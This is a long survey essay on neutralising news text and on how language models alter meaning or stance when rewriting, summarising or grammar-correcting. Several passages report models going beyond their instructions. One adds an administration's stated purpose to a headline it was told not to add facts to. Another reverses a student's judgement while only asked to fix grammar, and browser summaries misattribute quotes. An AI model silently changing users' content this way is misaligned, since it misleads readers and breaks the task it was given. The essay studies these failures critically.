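A program that neutralises a single article can't restore facts that the article left out. In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed generating a neutral article from a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event. They distinguish lexical bias, which comes from the choice of words, from informational bias, which comes from extra or speculative details that sway the reader, such as a clause suggesting that a president might interfere with a report before its release.

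Lee and colleagues trained models on 580 sets of articles, each with one from the left, one from the right and one from a centrist outlet as the target. They tested them on 100 further sets in which people had marked the biased passages, and scored the output as

$$\text{NEUTRAL} = \text{ROUGE-1} \times (1 - \text{BIAS})$$

ROUGE-1 is the percentage of the centrist article's words that also occur in the output. BIAS is the percentage of outputs that still contain at least one of the marked passages. The final score multiplies ROUGE-1 by the share of outputs with no marked passages, so a model can't score well by writing almost nothing. One summariser had a BIAS of only 6%, but it wrote about one sentence per event and covered 7.8% of the centrist article's words, so it scored 7.3. The best model scored 36.1, with 46.9% coverage and a BIAS of 23%. It had also been trained to recognise propaganda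 techniques. When people compared 50 pairs of outputs, 74% of their votes were that this model was less biased than a version without that training.

The metric counts a biased passage only if the model copies it word for word, so it misses paraphrases with the same slant. It also treats the centrist article as the right answer, and neither half of the formula tests whether the output is true. A printed sample from the best model appears to contradict itself: the Israeli prime minister is to address Congress next week on a visit to Washington, two weeks before he is due to visit the country.

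Most of the bias the models removed was informational. Lee and colleagues suggest that informational bias is easier to find because it often appears in only one of the two articles. Lexical bias was harder to remove, probably because it often consists of a word or two inside an otherwise useful sentence. The opposite is true of single texts, where a careful editor can safely change only the wording.

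But a fact that only one outlet reports may reflect better reporting rather than bias. Among the headlines about the immigration raids in Mississippi, only Breitbart's mentioned their record size. A model that learns to keep what both sides report would tend to drop that detail, whether or not it mattered to the story.

Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, try to make such choices visible. They build a graph of the events in all the articles, which links reports of the same event and records the moral judgements attached to each. They then give the graph and the articles to an LLM, which can in principle distinguish an event that one outlet left out from one that every outlet reported but described differently.

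Without guidance of this kind, there is little reason to expect a neutral summary. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured framing in news summaries written by 27 models and found it was often more common than in summaries written by people. The rates were especially high for science and public health.

Writing from several sources also requires deciding how much space to give each side, which is rarely an issue with a single sentence. AutoJourn's instructions for merging opposing views require that both be "equally represented". NeutraSum's training penalty likewise pushes a summary to be equally similar to the left and the right. Wikipedia's policy instead requires coverage in proportion to each view's support in reliable sources.

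Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model to give balanced answers to questions on controversial topics, deliberately departed from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They wanted people on each side to feel represented, so their definition allows a widespread moral position to count as much as peer-reviewed studies. To make this defensible, they excluded topics on which scientists agree and topics that call anyone's dignity into question. AutoJourn's merging instructions contain no such exclusion, and it takes opposing views from whatever thread the user selects. Wikipedia's policy illustrates the danger with Holocaust denial. An article that set one activist's account of the genocide against one denier's would give a tiny minority the same weight as an overwhelming consensus.

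## Which small edits change what a text says, and can automatic checks catch them?

Most neutralising edits are much smaller than deciding how much space each view deserves, which takes knowledge of a whole subject. Many replace a single word, and an editor can make dozens of them without feeling that the story has changed, even though some add or remove a fact.

In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) classified 100 Wikipedia edits meant to make articles more neutral. They found epistemological bias in 43 and framing bias in 57. Pryzant and colleagues later adopted both classes. The first four rows of the table are examples of epistemological bias, and the last two are examples of framing bias.

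| Type of wording | Share | Before | After | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factive verbs | 3% | Research "revealed" that meditation produces a unique state | Research "indicated" it | Readers may now doubt the finding |
| Entailments | 25% | Kelly "murdered" three policemen | He "killed" them | The crime is now unsaid |
| Assertive verbs | 11% | Kuypers "claimed" that the press favours liberal views | Kuypers "stated" it | The hint of doubt is gone |
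| Hedges | 4% | A "possibly higher" standard of living | A "higher" one | A possibility became a fact |
| Intensifiers | 19% | "Fantastic" reproductions of an artist's work | "Accurate" reproductions | Praise became a factual claim |
| One-sided terms | 38% | Israeli forces "liberated" eastern Jerusalem | They "captured" it | The approval is gone |

Changing "fantastic" to "accurate" in a description of a reproduction removes praise but also adds a factual claim that needs checking, since a reproduction can be fantastic without being accurate. It is easy to approve the edit without noticing the new claim.

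### Factive verbs and verbs of reporting

A factive verb presupposes that the clause after it is true. One of the models built by Pryzant and colleagues replaced "exposed" with "described" in the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician". The original headline presupposes that McCain is unprincipled. The edit removes that presupposition, so readers learn only that somebody has called him unprincipled.

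Changing "revealing a vast world conspiracy" to "alleging" one goes further than changing it to "describing" one. "Describing" is roughly neutral, but "alleging" suggests that the writer has no proof. An editor who replaces a factive verb such as "reveal" therefore has to choose between a neutral verb such as "said" and one that casts doubt on the claim, such as "claimed" or "alleged". Pryzant and colleagues report that their models had particular trouble with edits that replace factive and assertive verbs.

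### Hedges and attributed opinions

A hedge such as "may" or "possibly" weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. In one headline, what an attacker shouted "proves" terrorism is still here, and the neutral version changes this to "may prove". The original implies the neutral version but not the reverse, because "may prove" allows for the shout proving nothing.

A hedge makes a claim more accurate only when the writer can't be certain of it. Recasens and colleagues give the example of an editor who changed "will" to "may" in a prediction that ending the profit motive "will decrease the rate of medical innovation". The edit helped because nobody can be certain of that forecast. But if a council's minutes record a vote to end a shelter's funding, writing that the council "may have voted" to end it wrongly suggests that the vote is in doubt.

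Adding an attribution turns a claim into somebody's opinion. In a pair from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, the original sentence said a new downtown "will bring back" something the area has lost, and the editor changed this to what "its promoters hope" it will bring back. The edit replaces the forecast with a new claim, that the promoters have this hope, and that claim needs its own evidence.

A model that can't identify who holds an opinion may invent a vague holder. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst gave their model a sample rewrite to imitate, which changed "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" to "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". The rewrite removes both the warning to readers and the person giving it. It also adds a claim that concerns are growing, which nobody has measured. It still accuses the White House, because it treats the "unlawful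 actions" as fact.

### Missing actors

An edit can change "The council ended the shelter's funding" to "The shelter's funding was ended". The second sentence is true whenever the first is, but readers no longer learn who ended the funding. "The shelter's funding ended" also leaves out that anyone ended it, so it would be true even if a grant had run out. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) lists verbs used this way among the features of biased language, with "The pencil broke" as its example.

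Feroz and Kunst's second prompt allowed passive constructions "if this helps reduce perceived bias". The passive often will help, because readers have less to object to in a sentence that blames nobody. But it can do this by leaving out who acted, which is usually the main point in political news.

### Weaker words and vaguer nouns

One Wikipedia editor changed a description of the board game Go from "the deepest game in the world" to "one of the deepest". Readers lose little, because no one could have verified the superlative. In a sentence from the other Wikipedia sample, a computer engineer was "coerced into accepting a plea bargain"; in the edited version, he "accepted" one. Both versions are true if he was coerced, but the edited one omits that somebody forced him, which could matter more than the plea itself.

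Replacing a noun with a vaguer one can cause a similar problem. In "Jewish forces overcome Arab militants", an editor changed "militants" to "forces" to describe both sides with the same word. The edit is fair if both sides were armies, but if one was an irregular militia, it removes that distinction along with the disapproval.

A noun can sound vaguer than the one it replaces but have a more specific meaning. Another editor softened "Colombian terrorist groups" to "Colombian paramilitary groups". In Colombia, "paramilitary" usually refers to the right-wing armed groups that fought left-wing guerrillas such as the FARC, so using it for the FARC would be wrong.

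### Lost negations and qualifiers

The words that reverse a sentence's meaning are often short and easy to overlook. Morris and colleagues cite a review describing a film as "always watchable yet hardly memorable", in which the word-swapping program TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just". "Hardly" acts as a negation here, so replacing it turned a complaint into mild praise. In another review, the program changed "impossible" to "conceivable".

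Deleting a qualifier widens a claim without reversing it. One Wikipedia article said that Jewish communities had interacted with "other dominant peoples". The editor and the model both deleted "dominant", perhaps because it sounded like a value judgement. But the word also limited the claim to powerful peoples, and without it the sentence covers all other peoples.

### One headline in three versions

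Feroz and Kunst took ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite each one twice. The first prompt allowed it only to replace charged words with milder synonyms. The second allowed it to rephrase whole sentences in "a conservative communication style". Both prompts told it to keep all criticism and not to add, delete or reorder any facts. One set looked like this:

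| Version | Headline | Line below the headline, on a new executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate | The White House "is targeting making it easier for businesses to discriminate" in hiring |
| Words swapped | Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate | The White House "is aiming at" the same thing |
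| Reframed | Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination | The White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations", which "could permit" discriminatory practices |

Replacing "attack" with "criticism" changes what the headline says about the executive order. A politician can attack a law by speaking against it or by doing something that weakens it. The headline uses the second sense, because an executive order is an instruction to government agencies. "Criticism" is a synonym only for the first, since a president could criticise the Civil Rights Act without changing how anyone enforces it.

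"Criticism" describes the motive for the order rather than the order itself, so the swap replaces an act with a remark. It also doesn't fit the rest of the headline, because a criticism can't give anyone permission to do anything. The word is partly defensible, since a president who signs such an order presumably objects to the law or to the way agencies apply it, so the order does express a criticism. The line below the headline also mentions the order, which lets readers correct their first impression. Unintended changes in meaning like this one are the same wrong-sense errors that word-swapping programs often make.

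Feroz and Kunst say this version fully preserves the original's propositional content, which is hard to accept. "Trump's new order on the Civil Rights Act" would have removed the hostility of "attack" and described the event more precisely.

The reframed version changes more. "Stance" again makes the order sound like an opinion. "Viewed as" leaves out who holds the view, so the statement would be true even if only one person held it. The claim about simpler hiring regulations is not in the original headline or the line below it. Feroz and Kunst call it the policy's stated purpose, so the model has added the administration's side, against its instructions.

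The original overclaimed, which partly justifies the model's edit. "A license to discriminate" is a forecast about how employers and courts will behave, and "could permit" is a fair hedge for it. The line below accuses the White House of wanting more discrimination, which is much harder to show than that the order will cause it. A more careful rewrite might be "Trump's new order on the Civil Rights Act will let employers discriminate, columnist argues", which keeps the act and the accusation and attributes the accusation to a columnist.

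### When a less biased version is less accurate

Suppose a court has convicted a shelter's director of theft, and a newspaper writes that an audit "revealed" that money was missing. A model changes "revealed" to "alleged". Most readers would probably call the new sentence more neutral, but it is less accurate because it presents a settled matter as open.

Recasens and colleagues call epistemological bias bidirectional because a writer can presuppose something false or disputed, or cast doubt on something everyone accepts. Their examples include edits in both directions. In an article about a conspiracy theory, one editor changed "pointed out" to "said". In an article about slavery, another changed "clearly states" to "points out" in a sentence about the cruelty of the practice. Recasens and colleagues consider a factive verb such as "point out" unbiased if reliable sources accept the claim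 that follows it.

The right verb therefore depends on the evidence:

| State of the evidence | "Revealed that" | "Said that" | "Alleged that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources accept the claim | Accurate | True, but hides that the matter is settled | Misleading |
| Reliable sources disagree | Overclaims | Accurate, if the speaker is named | Leans towards disbelief |
| Reliable sources reject the claim | False | Misleading without a correction | Too generous |

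A tool that always softens "revealed" and "exposed" may be right more often than wrong in partisan headlines, where writers may use these verbs far more often than the evidence allows. That is less likely in court reports or investigative journalism, where the verbs often rest on documents.

An editor can decide which word to use by asking whether evidence could settle the claim and, if so, whether it has. No document could establish that McCain is unprincipled, so "described" is the better verb, preferably with the name of whoever described him that way. A conviction, an official record or agreement among reliable sources justifies the stronger word.

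Some words make several claims that need to be checked separately. "Murdered" means killed unlawfully and intentionally. The Kelly in the Wikipedia example is the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly, who was hanged in 1880 for murdering one of the three policemen. "Murdered three policemen" therefore overstates the verdict, but changing "murdered" to "killed" leaves the verdict out. The most accurate version would be longer, because it would report three killings and one murder conviction.

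A model that sees only the sentence can't tell whether it is true. Feroz and Kunst warn that their method would work just as well on false headlines. They didn't select their headlines for accuracy, so they can't tell whether their rewrites made readers more open to true reporting or to errors.

### Why overlap scores miss reversals

Pryzant and colleagues used BLEU to compare each system's output with the Wikipedia editor's version. Copying the biased sentence unchanged scored 91.33 out of 100. Four systems that edited the sentences scored lower, between 84.95 and 89.03, and the researchers' own best model reached only 93.94.

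The formula explains why doing nothing scores so well:

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the comparison text, and b is a penalty for output that is too short. The sentences in this test averaged 26 words, and the editor had changed or deleted one. If that word is in the middle, the unedited copy shares 25 of 26 single words, 23 of 25 pairs, 21 of 24 triples and 19 of 23 four-word sequences with the editor's version, for a BLEU score of about 89. An edit near either end of the sentence lowers the score less.

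Nothing in this calculation depends on which word differs. Replacing "end" with "stop" in the council sentence costs exactly as much as replacing it with "extend". Applying the formula to the Civil Rights Act headline gives an even stranger ranking:

| Version compared with the original headline | BLEU |
|---|---|
| "… is not a license to discriminate" | 78 |
| Words swapped | 57 |
| Reframed | 31 |

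By this measure, a flat denial preserves the content best. Unsurprisingly, BLEU correlated only weakly (0.16) with people's ratings of meaning in Pryzant and colleagues' evaluation.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness, in its case because opposites tend to have similar embeddings. Pauli and colleagues included 50 rewrites of news headlines in their test of the measures. One planted error changed a headline about the Chinese and Brazilian presidents' lunch so that China's president lunches with the Brazilian first lady. On these headlines, the correlation with human ratings of content was −0.82 for BLEU and −0.50 for cosine similarity. Both measures tended to give higher scores to rewrites that people rated lower, because the false versions had stayed closer to the original wording than the faithful ones.

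Pauli and colleagues also tried a measure that takes the requested change into account. A language model estimates the probability of each word in the rewrite under three instructions: to rewrite the source in the new style, to paraphrase it and to repeat it. The score uses the highest of the three:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \max\big(p_i^{\text{style}},\; p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\; p_i^{\text{repeat}}\big)$$

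A word that is unlikely under all three, such as "lady" in the lunch headline, lowers the score. The method worked fairly well across all 500 samples, with a correlation of 0.57, but on the news headlines the correlation fell to 0.09, no better than chance. Asking a large model directly for a rating gave 0.80 on the same headlines.

### Testing entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. A two-way test accepts a rewrite y of a source x only if each follows from the other:

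$$\min\big(P(x \Rightarrow y),\; P(y \Rightarrow x)\big) \ge \tau$$

A perfect entailment model would give these answers for the edits discussed so far:

| Edit | Does the rewrite follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|
| "murdered" to "killed" | Yes | No |
| "will" to "may" | Yes | No |
| Removing the actor | Yes | No |
| "possibly higher" to "higher" | No | Yes |
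| "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" | No | No |
| "attack" to "criticism", of an order | No | No |
| "claimed" to "stated" | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the middle column means the rewrite contains something the source doesn't support, and a "no" in the last column means it has lost something from the source. A reversal gets a "no" in both columns.

A check that requires entailment in both directions also rejects some good neutralisation. A quarter of the edits that Recasens and colleagues examined were changes like "murdered" to "killed", which deliberately remove an entailment, so the check would reject at least that share of the Wikipedia editors' work. It would also accept a change from "stated" to "claimed" as readily as the reverse, so a propagandist could add doubt to every quotation and still pass.

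The test is more useful to a news editor as a way to find changes that need attention. Additions that the original doesn't support are nearly always errors. The editor has to judge each omission, because the missing part may have been an unfounded accusation or the main fact of the story.

### Checking one claim at a time

A long sentence can contain one false claim among several true ones, so many newer systems split a text into separate claims before checking it. Applied to a rewrite, the procedure is:

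1. List the claims in the rewrite.
2. Check whether the source supports each one. This finds additions.
3. List the claims in the source and check each against the rewrite. This finds losses.

For the reframed MSNBC text, step 2 should flag the claim about simplifying hiring regulations. Step 3 should flag the original's accusation that the White House aims to make discrimination easier, because the rewrite presents this as only a possible side effect.

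Most published accuracy figures cover only step 2. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the latest ones, from a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It contains 29,320 claims, each paired with a document and labelled by people as supported or unsupported. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Guessing scores 50%.

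Hobbs and Hinson's own system scored 79.5%, matching the best published checker. It asks models from different providers about each part of a claim, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Two of those models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones.

The practical effect of those rates depends on how common errors are. If a newsroom's rewrites contained 1,000 claims and the software had altered 50 of them, a checker would catch about 34 of the altered claims and miss 16. It would also flag about 105 claims that were fine. With roughly three out of four warnings being false alarms, editors may well stop reading them.

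When the first two models were both highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. But this happened for only a fifth of the claims, so the rest still needed further checking.

Accuracy was also lower on summaries of full-length news articles, where the six leading rivals scored between 64% and 68% and GauntletScore scored 76%. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a language model explain its reasoning on about 24,000 claims from the same benchmark. Most claims only required finding a matching passage in the document, but about half of the news summaries required combining information from several places, which probably explains the lower accuracy.

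Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small checker and classified its mistakes. On general text, the most common mistake was accepting a claim because its words matched the document, even though its meaning didn't. On scientific claims, 41% of the errors came from rejecting a claim because the document didn't spell out every detail, and another 33% came from misreading negation or time. A larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but a leading checker seven times the size still rejected "Water boils at 100C" when the document gave the temperature as 212F.

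These weaknesses matter when checking rewrites. The checker may miss a one-word change because the sentence still matches its source almost perfectly, and it may wrongly flag a faithful rewording. The benchmark also consists largely of summaries and answers to questions, where errors tend to be bigger than a changed verb, so the 67% catch rate may be too optimistic for edits like "attack" to "criticism". A developer would need to test the checker on pairs of texts that differ by one word, with harmful and harmless changes mixed.

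### How the question changes the raters' answers

All these measures are judged against human ratings, which depend on what the raters are asked. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) validated an automatic measure of content preservation against human scores for 200 rewrites, ranging from 0 for "not similar" to 2 for "very similar". A measure can agree well with such ratings and still miss a one-word change that reverses the meaning.

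Morris and colleagues trace part of the problem to a ready-made questionnaire on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, whose scale runs from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". They asked raters about meaning instead and highlighted the characters that differed, but on average only about five out of ten raters chose the same answer on the five-point scale.

Highlighting matters because people often miss the important word on their own. Pryzant and colleagues showed crowdworkers sentences in which a Wikipedia editor had changed one biased word. The workers identified that word 54% of the time, while the software did so 76% of the time.

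Feroz and Kunst's checks on their headlines show most clearly how the choice of question affects the answer, because the same raters answered two questions about the same pairs. The raters, all Republicans or conservatives, first rated from 1 to 7 whether both versions conveyed the same core information. They also answered yes or no to whether any factual claim had changed, appeared or disappeared.

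| Rewrites | Same core information (1–7) | Judgements that a factual claim changed |
|---|---|---|
| Words swapped | 5.74 | 24.0% |
| Reframed | 5.31 | 38.1% |

A publisher could cite the middle column as evidence that the rewrites are faithful, while a critic could cite the last column, where the same raters reported a factual change in more than a third of their judgements on the reframed headlines. People asked about "core information" tend to overlook details, while people asked about factual claims tend to look for differences, and some raters may have counted a change of tone as a change of fact.

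Asking readers about the specific edit would be more informative than either. Researchers could show each reader only one version of the Civil Rights Act headline and ask whether the president had done something or said something. If readers of the original mostly answer "done" and readers of the swapped version mostly answer "said", the word "criticism" has misled the second group about an executive order.

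## How often do language models shift a text's position unasked?

Feroz and Kunst told their model to change how the headlines sounded, but language models sometimes change a text's position even when people ask only for corrected grammar, a livelier post or a short summary. How often this happens depends on the task and on how finely researchers measure a position. In tests from 2026, for example, browsers gave a left or right slant to about 5% of the neutral news articles they summarised, while GPT-5.4 failed to recover about 40% of stated opinions after turning them into arguments.

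### Editing an essay

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared models' edits with writers' own. They used 86 essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in which university students argued for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised a draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku. They tried five instructions: revise the essay, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it.

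The students' own revisions moved the essays' embeddings slightly and in many directions. The models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction, whichever company had built the model. Abdulhai and colleagues read the results and concluded that this shift was towards support for self-driving cars.

In their most striking example, Claude-haiku was asked to correct the grammar in a student's text. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude-haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's judgement. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, but dropped "perhaps" and added that this holds only until the country can introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence hardly makes sense, since a writer who thinks the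 benefits are greater has no obvious reason to say America isn't ready.

A second student favoured self-driving cars, but first listed four objections, including harm to other parts of the economy. When gpt-5-mini revised the paragraph, it replaced the list with an admission that the technology is imperfect. It also added a recommendation, calling continued investment "the responsible course". The revision still favoured self-driving cars, but made a more one-sided case for them.

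These examples come from a qualitative reading, so they don't show how often such changes happen. The results are also less worrying for someone who only wants typos fixed, because the prompt for "minimal" edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The expert's comments also covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model given them with a request to fix grammar was also being prompted to change the content. gpt-5-mini's grammar edits shifted the embeddings by 0.013 without the comments and 0.042 with them.

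### Counting shifts in short posts

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the shifts in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine models Twitter posts to improve and one-sentence arguments to turn into posts. The texts came from collections in which each one was already labelled as for or against a contested topic, such as abortion, gun control or feminism. They instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

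Five classifiers, each using a different embedding model, scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If x is the original's score and y is the rewrite's, the shift is

$$\beta = y - x$$

For example, a post against feminism that moves from 0.20 to 0.30 has a shift of 0.10. It still opposes feminism, but less firmly.

The main analysis excluded rewrites that reversed the text's position, because a user would probably reject them. Even in the remaining rewrites, Google's gemma-3-12b-it shifted the Twitter posts in favour of every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the shift wasn't simply partisan. It may come partly from a general tendency to write positively. That would fit the results for the student essays, where the models' general revisions increased positive language by 37–54%, while the students' own revisions barely changed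 it.

Including the rewrites that changed sides gave similar results. The other models also gave similar results, although their shifts on a few topics were not statistically significant. These models included OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the newest model in any of these tests.

Scores based on embeddings are rough, but one check supports the direction of the shifts. Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the test after telling the models to adopt various ideological viewpoints. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion shrank and even reversed, as expected if the scores track opinion.

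Developers can't reliably find these shifts by asking a model for its opinion, because the opinions that models expressed directly correlated only moderately with the shifts they introduced (0.41). For example, the models wrote favourably about atheism when asked for a statement, but tended to move other people's posts against it.

### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen found that a more careful instruction helps only partly. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories under three instructions. The instructions were to improve the story while keeping its meaning, to just rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

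Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, first-person pronouns and word length. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction, and the plain request to rewrite had about as much effect as the request to improve. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. With that request, the models added emotional words much less, but they still removed first-person pronouns almost as much.

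These are measures of style, and a story about a break-up takes no political position. However, the rewrites used fewer causal expressions, such as "because", and more abstract nouns, such as "realization". In one story, the writer gave a reason for being lonely: "As I've left school, I don't have many friends". GPT-5.4 changed this to "Since leaving school, I have not had many friends", which may only mean that the loneliness began then. Losing a reason this way in an opinion column would weaken the columnist's argument, even if the conclusion stayed the same.

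Van Nuenen took average cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 to confirm that the rewrites kept the content. This is weak evidence, because false near-copies scored higher in Adeola's test.

### When people let the model write

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A randomly chosen 55 could use gpt-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without it. An LLM then judged whether each essay argued that money does lead to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral.

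The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who used the model heavily than in the group without access. This is a relative increase: if 30% of essays in the group without access had been neutral, for example, the share among heavy users would be about 51%.

Participants were randomly given access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. Of the 55 people with access, 27 let the model write much of the text, and the other 28 used it for less than 40% or not at all. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, in which case some of the extra neutral essays reflect what the writers thought. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model changed anyone's position.

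The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone were with theirs. A developer who relies on user satisfaction could therefore miss this kind of change. Essays by people who used the model only for information or advice resembled those written without it.

### From a stance to an argument and back

A model can also write one person's argument and then tell another person what it says. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether the writer's stance stays the same through both steps. They used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In each trial, a model received a proposition and a stance and wrote an argument of up to 100 words. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read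 the argument and chose one of the five stances.

Running 100 trials for each stance gave a transition matrix T for each proposition, with five rows and five columns. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that stance i goes in and stance j comes out. With perfect preservation, the matrix would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the average of the diagonal entries over all N propositions:

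$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{5} T^{(s)}_{ii}$$

Random guessing would score 0.2. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7 with the standard prompts. The table shows four of the models. The last column adds up the cases in which the stance stayed on the same side, even if its strength changed, or stayed neutral.

| Model | SPR | Moderate stance became strong | Stance flipped | Neutral became an opinion | Same side |
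|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.954 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.673 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.923 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.158 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.683 |

GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" in 99.6% of trials but "agree" in only 14.7%, mostly because "agree" came back as "agree strongly". A 100-word argument has little room to show the difference. The loss still matters to a columnist who supports a tax rise with reservations, but it is much less serious than reversing the position. GPT-5.4 is clearly more faithful than Llama-4-Maverick by the measure in the last column, although its SPR is lower.

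Liu, Bien and colleagues tried several remedies on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, whose SPR was 0.570. Shuffling the order of the options, giving examples, and telling the model to check its answer all left the score between 0.569 and 0.589. They then added three changes to GPT-5.4, one on top of another:

| Configuration | SPR |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.593 |
| The model compares its output with the stance and corrects it | 0.613 |
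| It does so as an impartial third party | 0.637 |
| It also uses medium reasoning effort | 0.775 |

The gains had side effects. Before the extra reasoning was added, the self-checks turned some "agree" errors from exaggerations into reversals, raising the flip rate for that stance from 7.6% to 25.2%. The extra reasoning cut this rate to 1.0%, but it also lowered the recovery of neutral stances from 72.1% to 60.7%. A publisher of neutral reports might therefore prefer a configuration with a lower overall score.

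To find out which step caused the errors, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the model was told to agree, all 20 arguments opposed the proposition, so the error came from the writing step. When it was told to disagree, people judged the arguments moderate, but the model classified them as strong disagreement. The test covered only one proposition, which is an unusual one for an AI model to argue. Liu, Bien and colleagues also noticed that models had trouble with negated statements and with propositions containing words such as "ban".

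In these tests, the model starts from a label such as "agree" and has to invent the reasons, examples and tone, rather than edit an existing text. An existing text would already contain these, which should make its position easier to preserve. The 40% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5.4 would change the position of a finished article.

### Summaries of news articles

Summarising starts from an existing article, but the model has to leave most of it out. In *P3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied how summaries by models of the time, including the first version of ChatGPT, affected the political slant of news articles. A classifier labelled 500 articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. More than half of the summaries had a different label from their article, and about a quarter moved to a partisan extreme.

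Their results for human summaries cast doubt on those figures. In two standard collections, 57% and 61% of the reference summaries also had a different label from their articles. In one of the two, the label changed from left to right in 37.8% of cases. Human summarisers may distort articles too, but it seems unlikely that they do so on that scale. Chen and Wachsmuth's team found that short texts are harder to classify than whole articles, so many of the recorded shifts may be classification errors.

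Liu, Feng and colleagues also built a summariser, P3SUM, that used a classifier to keep the article's slant. It starts from random noise and refines the whole summary in repeated steps. After each step it adjusts the draft in the direction that makes the article's own label more probable:

$$S' = S + \lambda \nabla_{S}\, f(y \mid S)$$

Here S is the current draft as a set of numbers, y is the article's label, f is the classifier's score for that label, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. P3SUM, which was designed to preserve slant, kept the label in 54–55% of summaries across three collections, so it failed nearly half the time by this measure. The best of the other systems kept it in 49–54%. Telling the other models to preserve the slant had no consistent effect.

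Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, looked for a common political lean in language models' summaries of 20,344 American news articles. Summaries from several well-known models leaned towards the Democrats, most of all on gun control and healthcare.

In the largest recent test, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied three browsers in public use (Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet). In February and March 2026, they used each browser to summarize the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, which gave them 41,331 summaries.

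An LLM checked each summary against its article, sentence by sentence. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted. The share of supported sentences was highest for Edge (88.3%) and lowest for Chrome (76.6%).

Most of the faults were small. When Xia and colleagues checked 90 summaries by hand, entirely invented claims made up only about 5% of the faulty sentences, though they appeared in nine summaries, or one in ten. The most common errors concerned who said what, as when "A said X" and "B said Y" become "A and B said X and Y". In political news, this can assign an opinion to someone who never expressed it. A loss of precision can do similar damage. One article said that Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, and the summary said he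 had made none.

Another LLM judged how favourable each article and summary was to each party. Articles with a neutral stance towards a party stayed neutral more than 95% of the time. Many partisan articles became neutral too:

| Article's stance | Articles | Softened, on average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
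| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |

Some readers may welcome this, and users who ask for neutralisation want it. But the browser's user asked only for a summary and may not realise that the article took a side.

### Do the browsers favour one party?

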